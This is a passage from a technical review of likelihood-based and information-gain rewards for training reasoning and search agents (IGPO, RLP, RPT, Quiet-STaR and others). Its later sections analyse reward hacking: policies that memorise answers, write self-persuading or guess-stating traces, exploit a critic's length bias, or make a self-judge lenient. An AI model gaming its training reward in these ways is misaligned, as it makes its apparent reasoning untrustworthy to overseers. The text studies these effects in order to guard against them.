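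| P2S | 70.7 | 24.3 |

P2S beat RLPR, the best of the outcome-only likelihood methods, by 3.1 points on DROP and 1.3 on the medical questions. The word-overlap reward is a better control on DROP, because P2S without its process reward got the same score in Zhong and colleagues' ablation. The process reward therefore added 2.3 points, and P2S led by 2.9 in a comparison at 3 billion parameters. P2S's outputs settled at about 150 tokens, compared with 60 for the word-overlap reward.

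Choosing a good model chain seems essential. With a randomly chosen chain, accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2%, below the 68.4% reached with no process reward. P2S also gives later steps more weight, but its formula produces weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the first three steps and nearly 1 after that. In another ablation, replacing these with equal weights lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which is hard to believe for such a small change. All runs used the same random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown, and the 2.3-point gain from the process reward may be partly luck.

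### Information gain for search agents

A search agent writes a thought and a query, reads what the search engine returns, and repeats until it answers. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats each exchange as a turn. After every turn, the trainer appends a short remark that there is now enough information, followed by the reference answer, and measures the answer's log-probability per token. The turn's reward is the increase in this value since the previous turn. The final turn, in which the agent answers, gets a reward for word overlap with the reference (F1).

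The trainer normalizes the gains and the overlap rewards separately within each group of 16 rollouts. Each turn's credit is its own normalized reward plus all later ones, with $\gamma = 1$. The loss applies only to the text that the policy generated, not to the search results. To score every turn in a single pass, the trainer can append one copy of the answer for each turn and mask each copy so that it attends only to the text up to its own turn. This added less than 0.02% to the time per training step.

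Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with live web search and tested them on seven question sets. The combined reward raised average F1 from 51.9 to 60.2 for the 7B model and from 32.3 to 48.9 for the 3B model, compared with the overlap reward alone. Splitting their results by type of question shows where the gains helped. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts, and single-hop questions need only one:

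| Model and questions | Overlap reward only | Gain only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, single-hop | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| 3B, multi-hop | 26.2 | 31.8 | 45.6 |
| 7B, single-hop | 55.6 | 53.4 | 60.3 |
| 7B, multi-hop | 49.2 | 53.5 | 60.2 |

Both models did better with gain as the only reward than with overlap alone on all four multi-hop sets, but worse on all three single-hop sets. One would expect this if the main benefit is credit for useful intermediate searches. The larger improvement for the 3B model also makes sense, because a weak model often fails every attempt at a question and then learns nothing from the overlap reward.

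Wang and colleagues argue that the gain-only results show the reward is not open to hacking. Training did remain stable and accuracy rose, but a policy could still exploit the scorer in ways that F1 does not reveal. In a more direct test, the researchers removed the final answers from correct rollouts and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining text. For the 7B model, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of rollouts after IGPO training and 89.0% after training on overlap alone. However, a trace that mentions the answer in passing would also help Gemini, so the test does not distinguish sound reasoning from early disclosure.

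Their theoretical argument is even weaker. It assumes that a turn with clearer reasoning has a higher expected reward, and concludes that raising the reward reduces a lower bound on the error rate, but that bound can fall without the error rate falling.

IGPO scored below ordinary training on about 3.6% of test questions. Wang and colleagues trace many of these failures to ambiguous training questions, such as "Who is the author of Childhood?" The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that title, but the reference answer named someone else, so the turn got a reward of −0.81. Sarraute would also have been marked wrong under a reward for the final answer, but IGPO penalizes the search that found her as well.

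### Later versions for search and reading

 

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, object that IGPO pools the gains from all turns when it normalizes them. A first search starts from almost nothing, while a fourth builds on three sets of results, so their gains have different typical sizes. A²TGPO instead compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn of other rollouts on the question. It then sets the advantage of turn $t$, in a rollout whose final turn is $T$, to

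$$\hat A_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T-t}}\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\,\hat g_k + \hat R$$

where $\hat g_k$ is the normalized gain and $\hat R$ the normalized outcome reward. Dividing by the square root keeps early turns, which sum over more terms, from having much larger advantages than late ones. A²TGPO also changes the limit on how far one update may move the policy, allowing larger moves for turns with high gains.

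Comparing same-numbered turns removes, on average, the fixed penalty for each extra turn in the earlier example. It does not restore the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because the trainer divides each turn's gains by a different standard deviation. If all rollouts gain almost the same amount from their second search, tiny differences between them count as much as large differences at other turns. The comparison also becomes less fair at later turns, as Chen and colleagues found that the similarity between the contexts of same-numbered turns fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth.

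Across seven question sets and three base models, A²TGPO beat existing reinforcement learning methods by an average of 1.75 points on multi-hop questions and 1.69 on single-hop ones. Chen and colleagues describe IGPO as using plain probabilities and normalizing gains together with outcomes. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that this version scores 58.7 with the 7B model, 1.5 points below the version with log-probabilities and separate normalization.

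Other groups also report modest improvements. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards search queries by their information gain and reaches an average exact-match score of 43.0% with Qwen2.5-3B. That is 1.6 points above the best method with whole-rollout rewards, a much smaller improvement than the 16.6 F1 points that Wang and colleagues report for a model of the same size. The strength of the baseline probably explains part of the difference. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain earlier, to decide which partly finished searches get more continuations.

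*CIGPO* (2026) adapts IGPO to agents that read evidence over several turns. Its analysis of 3,972 rollouts gives the total gain for each kind of outcome:

| Outcome | Rollouts | Average total gain | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Invalid format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Gain and accuracy rise together, but *CIGPO* cautions that both may be higher because the questions are easier. The last row shows that an agent can collect useful evidence and still fail to present an answer. *CIGPO* suggests that future work withhold the gain reward from such rollouts, though this would also remove credit for the evidence the agent collected.

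*InfoPO* (2026), a method for agents that talk with users, rewards a turn based on how much the feedback it produced changes the agent's next action, which it measures by masking that feedback. On average, this reward equals the conditional mutual information between the feedback and the action, so it needs no reference answer. But feedback can change what an agent does without bringing it closer to the right result, so *InfoPO* combines this reward with one for completing the task. It relies more on information gain when the outcomes in a group hardly differ.

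### Changes of belief in Twenty Questions

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents to play Twenty Questions, in which the agent has 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. Another model, Qwen3-14B, knew the word and answered. After each reply, the trainer measured the probability that the policy gave to the secret word, which the researchers call its belief. The reward for turn $t$ was

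$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \max(g_t, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

where $g_t$ is the change in the log of that probability. The penalty covers bad formatting, repeated questions and the number of turns.

Because this reward clips negative gains, a policy could in principle earn extra reward by lowering the answer's likelihood and then raising it again. Yet clipping worked better than using the raw gains, compressing them with a smooth function, or measuring them with a lagged copy of the policy. A version that also rescaled the positive gains, borrowed from a method for written reasoning called PACR, worked almost as well. Auzina and colleagues attribute the failure of the unclipped version to large negative rewards that outweighed the outcome reward.

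The rules of the game suggest another reason. If the secret word fixes the reply $y$, then the probability of $y$ given that word is 1, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(a^* \mid h, y) = \frac{p(a^* \mid h)}{p(y \mid h)} \ge p(a^* \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far. A truthful reply can never make the secret word less probable to a perfect reasoner. In this game, negative gains come from the scorer's mistakes, wrong replies or questions without a clear answer, so clipping mostly discards noise. The delivery log in the earlier example was different, because genuine evidence pointed to the wrong supplier. Clipping may therefore be less suitable for ordinary research than for Twenty Questions.

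Other parts of the reward also discourage wavering. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best setting, a second rise from 0.2 to 0.6 adds only 0.11 to the reward, while repeated questions and extra turns are penalized. The number of questions and the share of repeats fell faster than under outcome-only training. Training collapsed when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or more.

On 433 unseen words, the agents found the secret word this often:

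| Training | 1.7B model (%) | 4B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| The same, then outcome reward | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| The same, then outcome and belief reward | 24.8 | 33.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, scored 14.4%. The agents also improved on tasks they had not trained on. In a murder mystery with five suspects, the belief-trained agents beat the outcome-trained ones by 24.5 points at the smaller size and 28.5 at the larger. In simulated customer service, they led by 5.1 and 11.1 points.

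However, the comparison changes two things at once. The outcome-only method gives one advantage to the entire game, while the new method calculates one for each turn. Some of the improvement may come from that change, since the penalties also vary by turn. In the belief curves, trained 4B agents raised the probability of the secret word more over a game than the other agents did, but the 1.7B agents showed no visible difference, even though their success rate rose by eight points.

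### Expected and realized information

A question can earn a high gain by luck. Suppose there are eight equally likely animals, four of them mammals, and the secret is a horse. "Is it a horse?" raises the probability of the right answer from 1/8 to 1, a gain of 2.08 in natural logarithms. "Is it a mammal?" raises it to 1/4, a gain of 0.69. But the horse question would gain only 0.13 for each of the other seven secrets, so its average gain is 0.38, while the mammal question gains 0.69 whichever animal is the secret.

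The gain in the game actually played is the *realized* information gain, and its average over all possible secrets and replies is the *expected* information gain. Training on realized gains will still favour the better question eventually, because they average to the expected gain, but every lucky guess adds noise. Training on the expected gain instead removes this noise, just as VeriFree removes the noise of sampling an answer.

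*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon et al., 2026) compares the two rewards in Twenty Questions. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, to reason before each question. To compute the expected gain, they fixed a list of 200 animals and had GPT-5 estimate the probability of the replies "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal. Training with the expected reward led to more informative questions and more solved games than training with the realized reward on animals, plants and countries, but not on celebrities. Only 100 of the 200 animals served as secrets in training, so the expected reward also taught the model to distinguish animals that the realized reward never used as targets.

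The expected reward does not depend on one reference answer, but it needs a list of all the plausible ones. Kriz and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong list by training a policy on 100 mammals while telling it that the secret could be any animal. The question "Is it a mammal?" received almost no reward because every candidate was a mammal. This policy did worse on non-mammals than the untrained model, and worse on mammals than a policy trained on 100 animals of all kinds. For a question such as the tenant's, nobody could list all the acceptable answers.

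Both kinds of reward can undervalue a question that is useless by itself but makes the next one informative. In an artificial diagnosis task with such questions, a policy that got credit for two steps learned to ask for the necessary context first and identified far more diseases than one that got credit for a single step. In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking ahead helped less.

A policy trained on a medical version of the game also asked better questions in MediQ, a simulated clinical dialogue. A separate model then made the diagnosis, and its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology (four more correct diagnoses in 95 cases) and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties (five more in 92 cases).

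### Turns that fetch facts and steps that only think

The largest improvements come from agents that search or ask questions, although *IG-Search* and A²TGPO report improvements no larger than those of P2S. The baselines for P2S already use the likelihood of the reference answer, while those for IGPO and the belief reward use only a reward for the final answer. Some of the improvement from IGPO and the belief reward may therefore come from using likelihood at all, rather than from assigning it to each turn. A fairer test would add the rollout's total information gain to the outcome reward as a single number shared by every turn. None of these papers reports such a run, so the contribution of turn-level credit remains uncertain.

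The reward is still likely to work better on turns that fetch facts, because the agent chooses its query but does not write the search result. To make the reference answer more probable through the result, it has to find text relevant to the question. A pure reasoning step has no such constraint, since the policy writes every word the scorer reads. In the earlier example, the false claim that 7 leaves a remainder of 1 earned the highest gain because nothing outside the trace could contradict it.

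The boundaries between steps are also clearer for agents than in written reasoning. An agent's turn ends when a result arrives, and the probability of the reference answer often changes at that point for an identifiable reason. P2S divides written reasoning into segments of equal length, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a calculation.

But an agent's turn also contains a thought, and IGPO measures the reference answer's probability before the turn and after the search result, crediting the whole change to the thought and the query together. If the policy correctly guesses the answer in its thought and then runs a useless search, the turn can still earn a large gain. Also scoring the reference answer between the thought and the search result would separate the effect of the thought from that of the search.

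## Rewarding thoughts that help predict ordinary text

The methods described so far need questions with reference answers. In ordinary text, the words that come next can serve as the reference. A trainer can stop a textbook, news report or story at any point, let the model write a thought, and measure how much the thought raises the probability of the real continuation. This method can therefore use the huge text collections from *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. The drawback is that many words in ordinary text depend more on style than on reasoning.

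### Quiet-STaR

STaR trains a model on its own successful traces from answering questions. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to arbitrary text. The model writes a short thought after every token of a passage. A thought's reward is the log-likelihood of the next few true tokens given that thought, minus the average for the other thoughts sampled at that point. Scoring several tokens makes the reward depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what follows.

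Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, on technical web pages. The model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either test. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The thoughts hardly improved predictions for the average token and helped mainly with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

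Zelikman and colleagues note that thoughts would not help a perfect predictor. This agrees with the data processing inequality, which implies that thoughts can add only usable information.

### RLP

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper from Nvidia, reward each thought for a single token. The trainer picks one token at random from each document, and the policy writes 16 thoughts after reading the text before it. The reward for a thought $z$ is

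$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) - \log p_{\text{slow}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the true next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $p_\theta$ is the policy's prediction with the thought, and $p_{\text{slow}}$ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the policy without the thought.

Suppose the text reads "A train covers 180 km in 3 hours, so its average speed is" and the next token is "60". The slow copy gives "60" a probability of 0.2. Four thoughts, with invented probabilities, would earn these rewards in natural logarithms:

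| Thought | Probability of "60" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 180 by 3 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Remarks that a round number should follow | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Restates the sentence | 0.20 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Multiplies 180 by 3 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −1.19 |

RLP computes advantages with the leave-one-out baseline. It treats the reward as a fixed number and updates the policy only through the thought tokens, so unlike VeriFree and JEPO, it has no term that trains the policy to write "60" directly.

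### What the moving baseline does

The slow copy starts identical to the policy and moves 0.1% of the way towards it after every update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind, while a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. They add that the policy can't raise its reward by making the baseline worse, because the copy gets worse only after the policy does.

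In the printed algorithm, however, the baseline has no effect on training. The no-thought score is the same for all thoughts on a token, so it cancels out of the advantages, as RLPR's no-reasoning score does. If the slow copy gave "60" a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2, every reward in the table would rise by 1.39 and every advantage would stay the same. In a test of four update rates, average accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 39.5% and was highest at the chosen rate. If the software follows the printed algorithm, those differences are variation between runs. The baseline would affect training if the policy wrote only one thought per token, or if the trainer discarded thoughts with negative rewards.

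The cancellation also means that when every thought makes the true token less probable than no thought would, RLP still reinforces the least harmful one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing that it raises the average reward, and they expect the least harmful thoughts to become useful as training continues. They are right about the average reward, but their proof does not show that the thoughts will become useful.

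### What the paper proves about the reward

The main theorem concerns *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token. For any thought, the reward averaged over the possible true next tokens equals the slow copy's cross-entropy without the thought minus the policy's cross-entropy with it. A second result, again from Jensen's bound, is that the average reward never exceeds the improvement the policy would achieve by averaging its predictions over all possible thoughts. A third is that averaging the expected rewards over every position gives the improvement per token for the whole text.

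The main theorem works because the policy writes the thought before seeing the next token, which gives some protection against unfounded guesses. Suppose "examples" and "steps" are equally likely to come next, and each has a probability of 0.5 without a thought. A thought that picks one at random and raises its probability to 0.9 will be right half the time, but its average reward is −0.51.

But the theorem applies to any text that improves the prediction, whether it is a calculation or a remark about formatting. The reward also compares two sets of weights, so a positive reward may partly reflect general improvement in the policy that the slow copy's weights don't yet include.

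### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), a group led from Microsoft, have the model write a thought and then write its own prediction of the next token. Their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), gives a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. In the train example, the thought that divides 180 by 3 would lead to a reward of 1 in 60% of attempts. RPT is therefore a form of exact-match checking in which the text provides the reference answer.

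Dong and colleagues chose a match reward because they consider it hard to exploit. They object that Quiet-STaR's reward tends to favour thoughts that repeat the target token, though they report no experiment on this. But like VeriFree's reward, a match reward doesn't penalize unfounded confidence.

RPT also trains only on hard tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, and a pass-or-fail reward gives no training signal when all eight attempts at a token succeed. Before training, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters computes the entropy over its 16 most likely next tokens at each position, and the trainer drops positions where this entropy is low. This saves computation, but the filter can keep positions where the entropy is high only because several connectives would fit, such as "so" or "thus", and reasoning can't settle that choice.

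The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned to reason, and 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. Next-token accuracy on held-out problems was:

| Prediction | Entropy above 0.5 (%) | Above 1.0 (%) | Above 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, before RPT | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| After a thought, before RPT | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
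| After a thought, after RPT | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Most of the improvement in the last two rows came from learning to do the unfamiliar task at all. Thinking added three to four points over direct prediction and used up to 8,192 generated tokens per prediction.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP and RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9% on mathematics and science tests and RPT averaged 35.7%. When both trained on the same competition problems and RPT rewarded many more tokens, RLP's lead shrank to 1.7 points. A small base model will seldom guess a hard token correctly, so a reward for correct guesses gives it little to learn from. Dong and colleagues started RPT from a reasoning model and left base models to future work, so this comparison may not reflect how RPT performs in its intended setting.

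### Results before and after later training

Both groups also tested whether the benefit survives later training. For RLP, this consisted of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces followed by reinforcement learning with a verifier. For RPT, it was reinforcement learning on 256 questions with checkable answers. The control was ordinary pretraining on the same text for the 1.7B model, about 200 billion more tokens of ordinary pretraining for Nvidia's 12B Nemotron model, and the unmodified starting model for RPT. Average accuracy was:

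| Method and model | Control, before (%) | Method, before (%) | Control, after (%) | Method, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLP, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.9 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| RLP, Nemotron 12B | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| RPT, distilled Qwen 14B | 51.2 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 58.3 |

(For the 1.7B model, the RLP paper divides the sum of five mathematics scores by six. The first row corrects this, which raises all four averages but hardly changes the gaps.)

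RLP's lead over the control shrank with later training, from 5.2 to 2.7 points for the small model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the 12B model, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe its gains as compounding with that training. After later training, the 12B model without RLP scored higher on science questions when it sampled its answers, 66.9% to 64.8%.

Much of the 12B model's initial gain probably came from learning to present usable answers. RLP also helped an earlier version of this model, taken after a fifth of its pretraining. That version's sampled accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, rose from 8.7% to 20.7%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

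The 1.7B result depends partly on a weak control. Ordinary pretraining on the same billion tokens lowered the model's MMLU score from 50.1% to 42.0%, while RLP raised it to 56.1%. In mathematics, RLP led ordinary pretraining by only about one point.

A stricter comparison approximately matched the amount of computation. After RLP on 170 million tokens of question-and-answer data, the 1.7B model averaged 43.4%, compared with 38.0% after ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens and 34.2% with neither. (The appendix gives 35.6% for the 6-billion-token run, but in the main results that figure belongs to a different run.) To match computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues count each generated token as one training token. They argue that this overstates RLP's computation, because generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates,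 so these tokens require computation for both generation and training.

RPT kept its lead after later training, but the 5.6-point difference amounts to only about 11 of the 200 test questions. Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the competition problems, and accuracy fell sharply to 10.7%. Such training can therefore damage a reasoning model, but it is a poor baseline for judging RPT. Reinforcement learning on the final answers to the same problems would have been a closer comparison.

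### Paying for style

In the train example, the remark about a round number received a positive advantage without any calculation. The reward can even be higher for such remarks than for real reasoning. A thought about a page's formatting that raises the probability of a formatting symbol from 0.4 to 0.8 gains 0.69, while a deduction that raises the probability of a theorem's name from 0.10 to 0.15 gains only 0.41.

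Many published thoughts are about how the text will continue, including its style and formatting. One RLP thought, written partway through a news report about a school ornament competition, predicts that the article will add a detail, such as what the winners receive, and recommends keeping the "neutral news tone". RLP's training prompt includes an explicit instruction to continue in the same style. The RPT model's thoughts discuss whether the next token is a space, a backslash or the start of a new section. In *Quiet-STaR*, one helpful thought before the phrase "trickiest for students" reads "to be the more difficult", which is closer to a rough draft of the sentence than to reasoning about it.

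Style probably does not dominate the reward, for two reasons. A well-trained model already picks up most of a text's style without generating a thought, so a thought can add little. RLP also compares thoughts with one another, so a remark that appears in all of them earns no advantage. Quiet-STaR's benefits are concentrated on theorem names and proof steps, which is consistent with this.

Better scores on mathematics tests are also evidence against pure style learning, but they do not show that the model learned its reasoning from the text. RLP raised the 1.7B model's average accuracy to between 41.4% and 43.4% when trained on each of six data sets, including competition mathematics, academic papers and web data. Such similar gains from such different text could mean that the model mostly learned a general habit of thinking before it answers. The limit on output length had a much larger effect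 than the choice of data set. RLP reduced average accuracy from 34.0% to 11.5% with a limit of 64 tokens, but raised it to 42.2% with a limit of 2,048. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not report a run that scored thoughts against tokens from unrelated documents, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Their "web crawl" data also consist of question-and-answer pairs drawn from web pages, so they are less like ordinary text than the name suggests.

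Scoring meaning instead of wording is another way to reduce the influence of style. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to predict a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle of a passage. A judge model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real text. On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 20.6% to 27.2%. After further training with a verifier, it led the same model without this stage by 2.3 points. But using a judge reintroduces a verifier. A trainer could instead choose targets that depend more on reasoning, such as the equations in a new paper.

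### Cost and later work

RLP generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens at most, to score one token of text. In the 200-step runs, it read 170 million tokens and applied the reward to about 100,000 of them. Each step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues present the reward as available at every position, but applying it everywhere would multiply the compute needed for generation by the length of each document. Because it needs so much compute, RLP is practical as a short stage late in pretraining. The 12B model's main run used it for only 250 million tokens, after 19.8 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

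Thoughts also make a model slower to use. To address this, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages, and the last stage uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary next-token prediction without written thoughts. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats ordinary next-token training as a decision with a built-in reward and adjusts that reward directly, without sampling thoughts.

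*LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea to looped models, which reuse their layers several times before each prediction, and concentrates its updates on hard tokens. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticizes the next-token reward as a "pseudo-reward" because raw text contains no objective signal of correctness, and uses verifiable rewards on reasoning tasks instead.

The largest models in the RLP and RPT experiments have 14 billion parameters. RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-14B-Base from 60.7% to 65.0% after training on a billion tokens. That experiment had no control model given ordinary pretraining on the same text, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding the thoughts.

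## When the model being trained scores its own reasoning

In RLP, as in most of the methods described so far, the policy writes the reasoning and also computes the probability that sets its reward. This avoids the need for a second model, but it makes a rising reward hard to interpret. The reasoning may have improved, or the policy may have begun to assign the target a higher probability after reasoning that is no better than before.

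### Three ways to raise the score without better reasoning

The simplest way for the policy to raise its score is to learn the answer. Suppose the policy gives 408 a probability of 0.2 after its traces for "What is 17 × 24?", and this rises to 0.7 after several passes through the data. If the policy now gives 408 a probability of 0.65 without a trace, it has mostly memorised the product. The answer term in VeriFree and JEPO encourages this. Methods without that term can still teach the answer by reinforcing traces that state it. In an extreme case, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the traces almost vanished on proofs, and the models did no better than after supervised fine-tuning.

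A no-reasoning baseline exposes this problem if the current policy computes it. Suppose the probability of the reference answer without a trace was 0.1 before training. The gain from the trace, in natural logarithms, then falls from 0.69 to 0.07 even though the reward more than triples. A copy of the policy frozen before training would still give a no-trace probability of 0.1, so the effect of memorising the answer would count as a gain from the reasoning. Neither baseline stops the memorising, because both leave the answer term unchanged and both cancel when the trainer compares traces on the same question.

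Training may also favour reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely only under the policy itself. For example, the policy might tend to open with "Let us check carefully" when it leans towards "no" and with "Let us see" when it leans towards "yes". Because the same weights score the trace, the policy can learn to treat the opening as a sign of the answer. This raises its score, even though the opening would not help another model predict the answer. Comparing the score with a no-reasoning baseline still gives the opening full credit, because the baseline is computed without it.

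Finally, text can raise the score without being an inference. A trace might begin with "The answer is probably 408" and add some working afterwards. It might also lead the scorer to expect a particular answer format. For the equation $5x - 3 = 5$, the remark "Answers should be fractions in lowest terms" moves probability from "1.6" to "8/5" without solving anything. A reward measured against a no-reasoning baseline gives both kinds of text full credit. A log-likelihood reward, as in RLP, penalizes unfounded guesses on average, but once the policy has seen the question a few times, it can avoid the penalty by confidently stating the remembered answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that rewarding correct final answers encourages guessing and checking, since the reward doesn't distinguish a derived answer from one found by search.

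Swapping scorers can distinguish some of these cases. The table uses invented numbers. In every row, the trained policy gives the reference answer a probability of 0.70 after its new traces, up from 0.20 before training.

| What changed | Initial model, no trace | Initial model, new traces | Trained model, no trace | Trained model, new traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy learned the answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
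| Its traces persuade only itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Its traces state a lucky guess | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Its reasoning improved | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The last two rows are identical, so changing the scorer cannot distinguish a stated guess from sound reasoning. Someone has to read or alter the trace to do that. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cut traces short at successive points and make the model answer, expecting a model that uses a shortcut to earn its reward unusually early. They tested this on planted loopholes with pass-or-fail rewards.

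### Whether other models find the reasoning useful

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a policy that scores itself and then showed its traces to other models. During training, the scorer reads the trace without the question, so it cannot answer from the question and ignore the reasoning. The reward is

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid z) - \log \pi_0(a^* \mid z_0)$$

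where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $z_0$ is a trace which that copy wrote for the same question. The gradient also trains the policy to predict the answer from its trace.

With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version whose scorer was also given the question. The two versions differed by about a point on three other tests, but by 13 points on MMLU. On sums of many numbers, the untrained model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total, while the trained model added them one at a time.

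The GSM8K traces remained informative to Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 could not decipher a sophisticated private code, so the traces must express their reasoning in ordinary language. This is good evidence against persuasion that works only on the policy. It is much weaker evidence against stated guesses, because GPT-2 can use a trace containing "The answer is 42" as well as any other model can.

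Viteri and colleagues reply that a model cannot reliably compute the answer while it reads the question, so it has to reason in the trace. That is plausible for long arithmetic, but on a multiple-choice question the model may favour the right option before it writes the trace. Hiding the question does not rule out memorised answers either, because the trace could restate the question and let the model recall the answer.

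### Choosing a scorer

A trainer can use the current policy, a slowly updated copy, a frozen copy or an unrelated model to score the reasoning. With any of these, a trace can still contain a guess at the answer.

| Scorer | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | It keeps up with new kinds of reasoning | The reward changes with every update, and the scorer learns the answers |
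| Slowly updated copy | It prevents sudden changes in the reward | Memory for a second model, which eventually learns what the policy has learned |
| Frozen copy | It cannot learn the answers or a new private code | Memory, and fixed biases that the policy can learn to exploit |
| Unrelated model | It does not share the policy's own quirks | Memory, and it may not follow a sound argument |

NOVER scores with a slowly updated copy of the model and *CIGPO* with a frozen one, while RLP uses a slowly updated copy only for its no-thought baseline. A slowly updated copy stays close to a frozen one in a short run, but it follows the policy in a long run and so protects less against learned answers. If it moves 0.1% of the way towards the policy at each update, as in RLP, it absorbs less than a fifth of a lasting change in the policy in 200 updates and half of it in about 700.

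A frozen scorer ensures that any rise in the reward comes from the text. The text may still exploit the scorer's biases, and more training gives the policy more time to find them. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt will turn out, as the only reward. When the reward was the critic's raw score, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Adjusted continuous scores worked at first, but every such run declined later as the policy exploited the remaining length bias. The paper's final method kept response length within 13% of its starting value and performed about as well as training with a verifier. A frozen scorer can therefore work, but may need careful calibration first.

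Sharing weights between a generator and its judge causes a different failure. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains one model both to write responses and to check them against a list of requirements. The paper warns that the checker can become more permissive towards the model's own responses, which raises rewards without improving the responses. To prevent this, the method trains the checker on trusted examples and the model's recent outputs, takes several votes on each requirement, and penalizes excessive approval. Without the recent outputs, accuracy on an instruction-following test reached 74.8%, compared with 73.9% for the baseline, and adding them brought a larger improvement. A likelihood scorer's weights can drift in the same way, although it gives no verdict that could become permissive.

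Using an unrelated model as the scorer is the strongest protection against reasoning that raises the reference answer's likelihood only under the policy itself, though it changes what the policy learns to write. If the scorer is much weaker than the policy, it may not reward a correct step that it cannot use. Models trained on similar text may also share some biases, so agreement between two scorers is better evidence when the scorers differ in size and origin.

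### Predicting how equations end

*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) used two such outside scorers to test how much of a likelihood gain a shortcut could explain. The study split 1,363 equations from 138 recent papers in mathematics and theoretical physics, each at a point in its middle third. A model read the preceding 10,000 characters and the start of the equation, then forecast the hidden ending. A scorer then read the equation completed with this forecast, followed by the start of the same equation again, and assigned a probability to the true ending.

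The scorers were Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Both scored the forecast without access to the reasoning behind it. Ranard points out that a reward computed this way would shape the reasoning only indirectly, whereas a scorer that reads the reasoning pushes it towards whatever that scorer rates highly.

#### Clipped token scores

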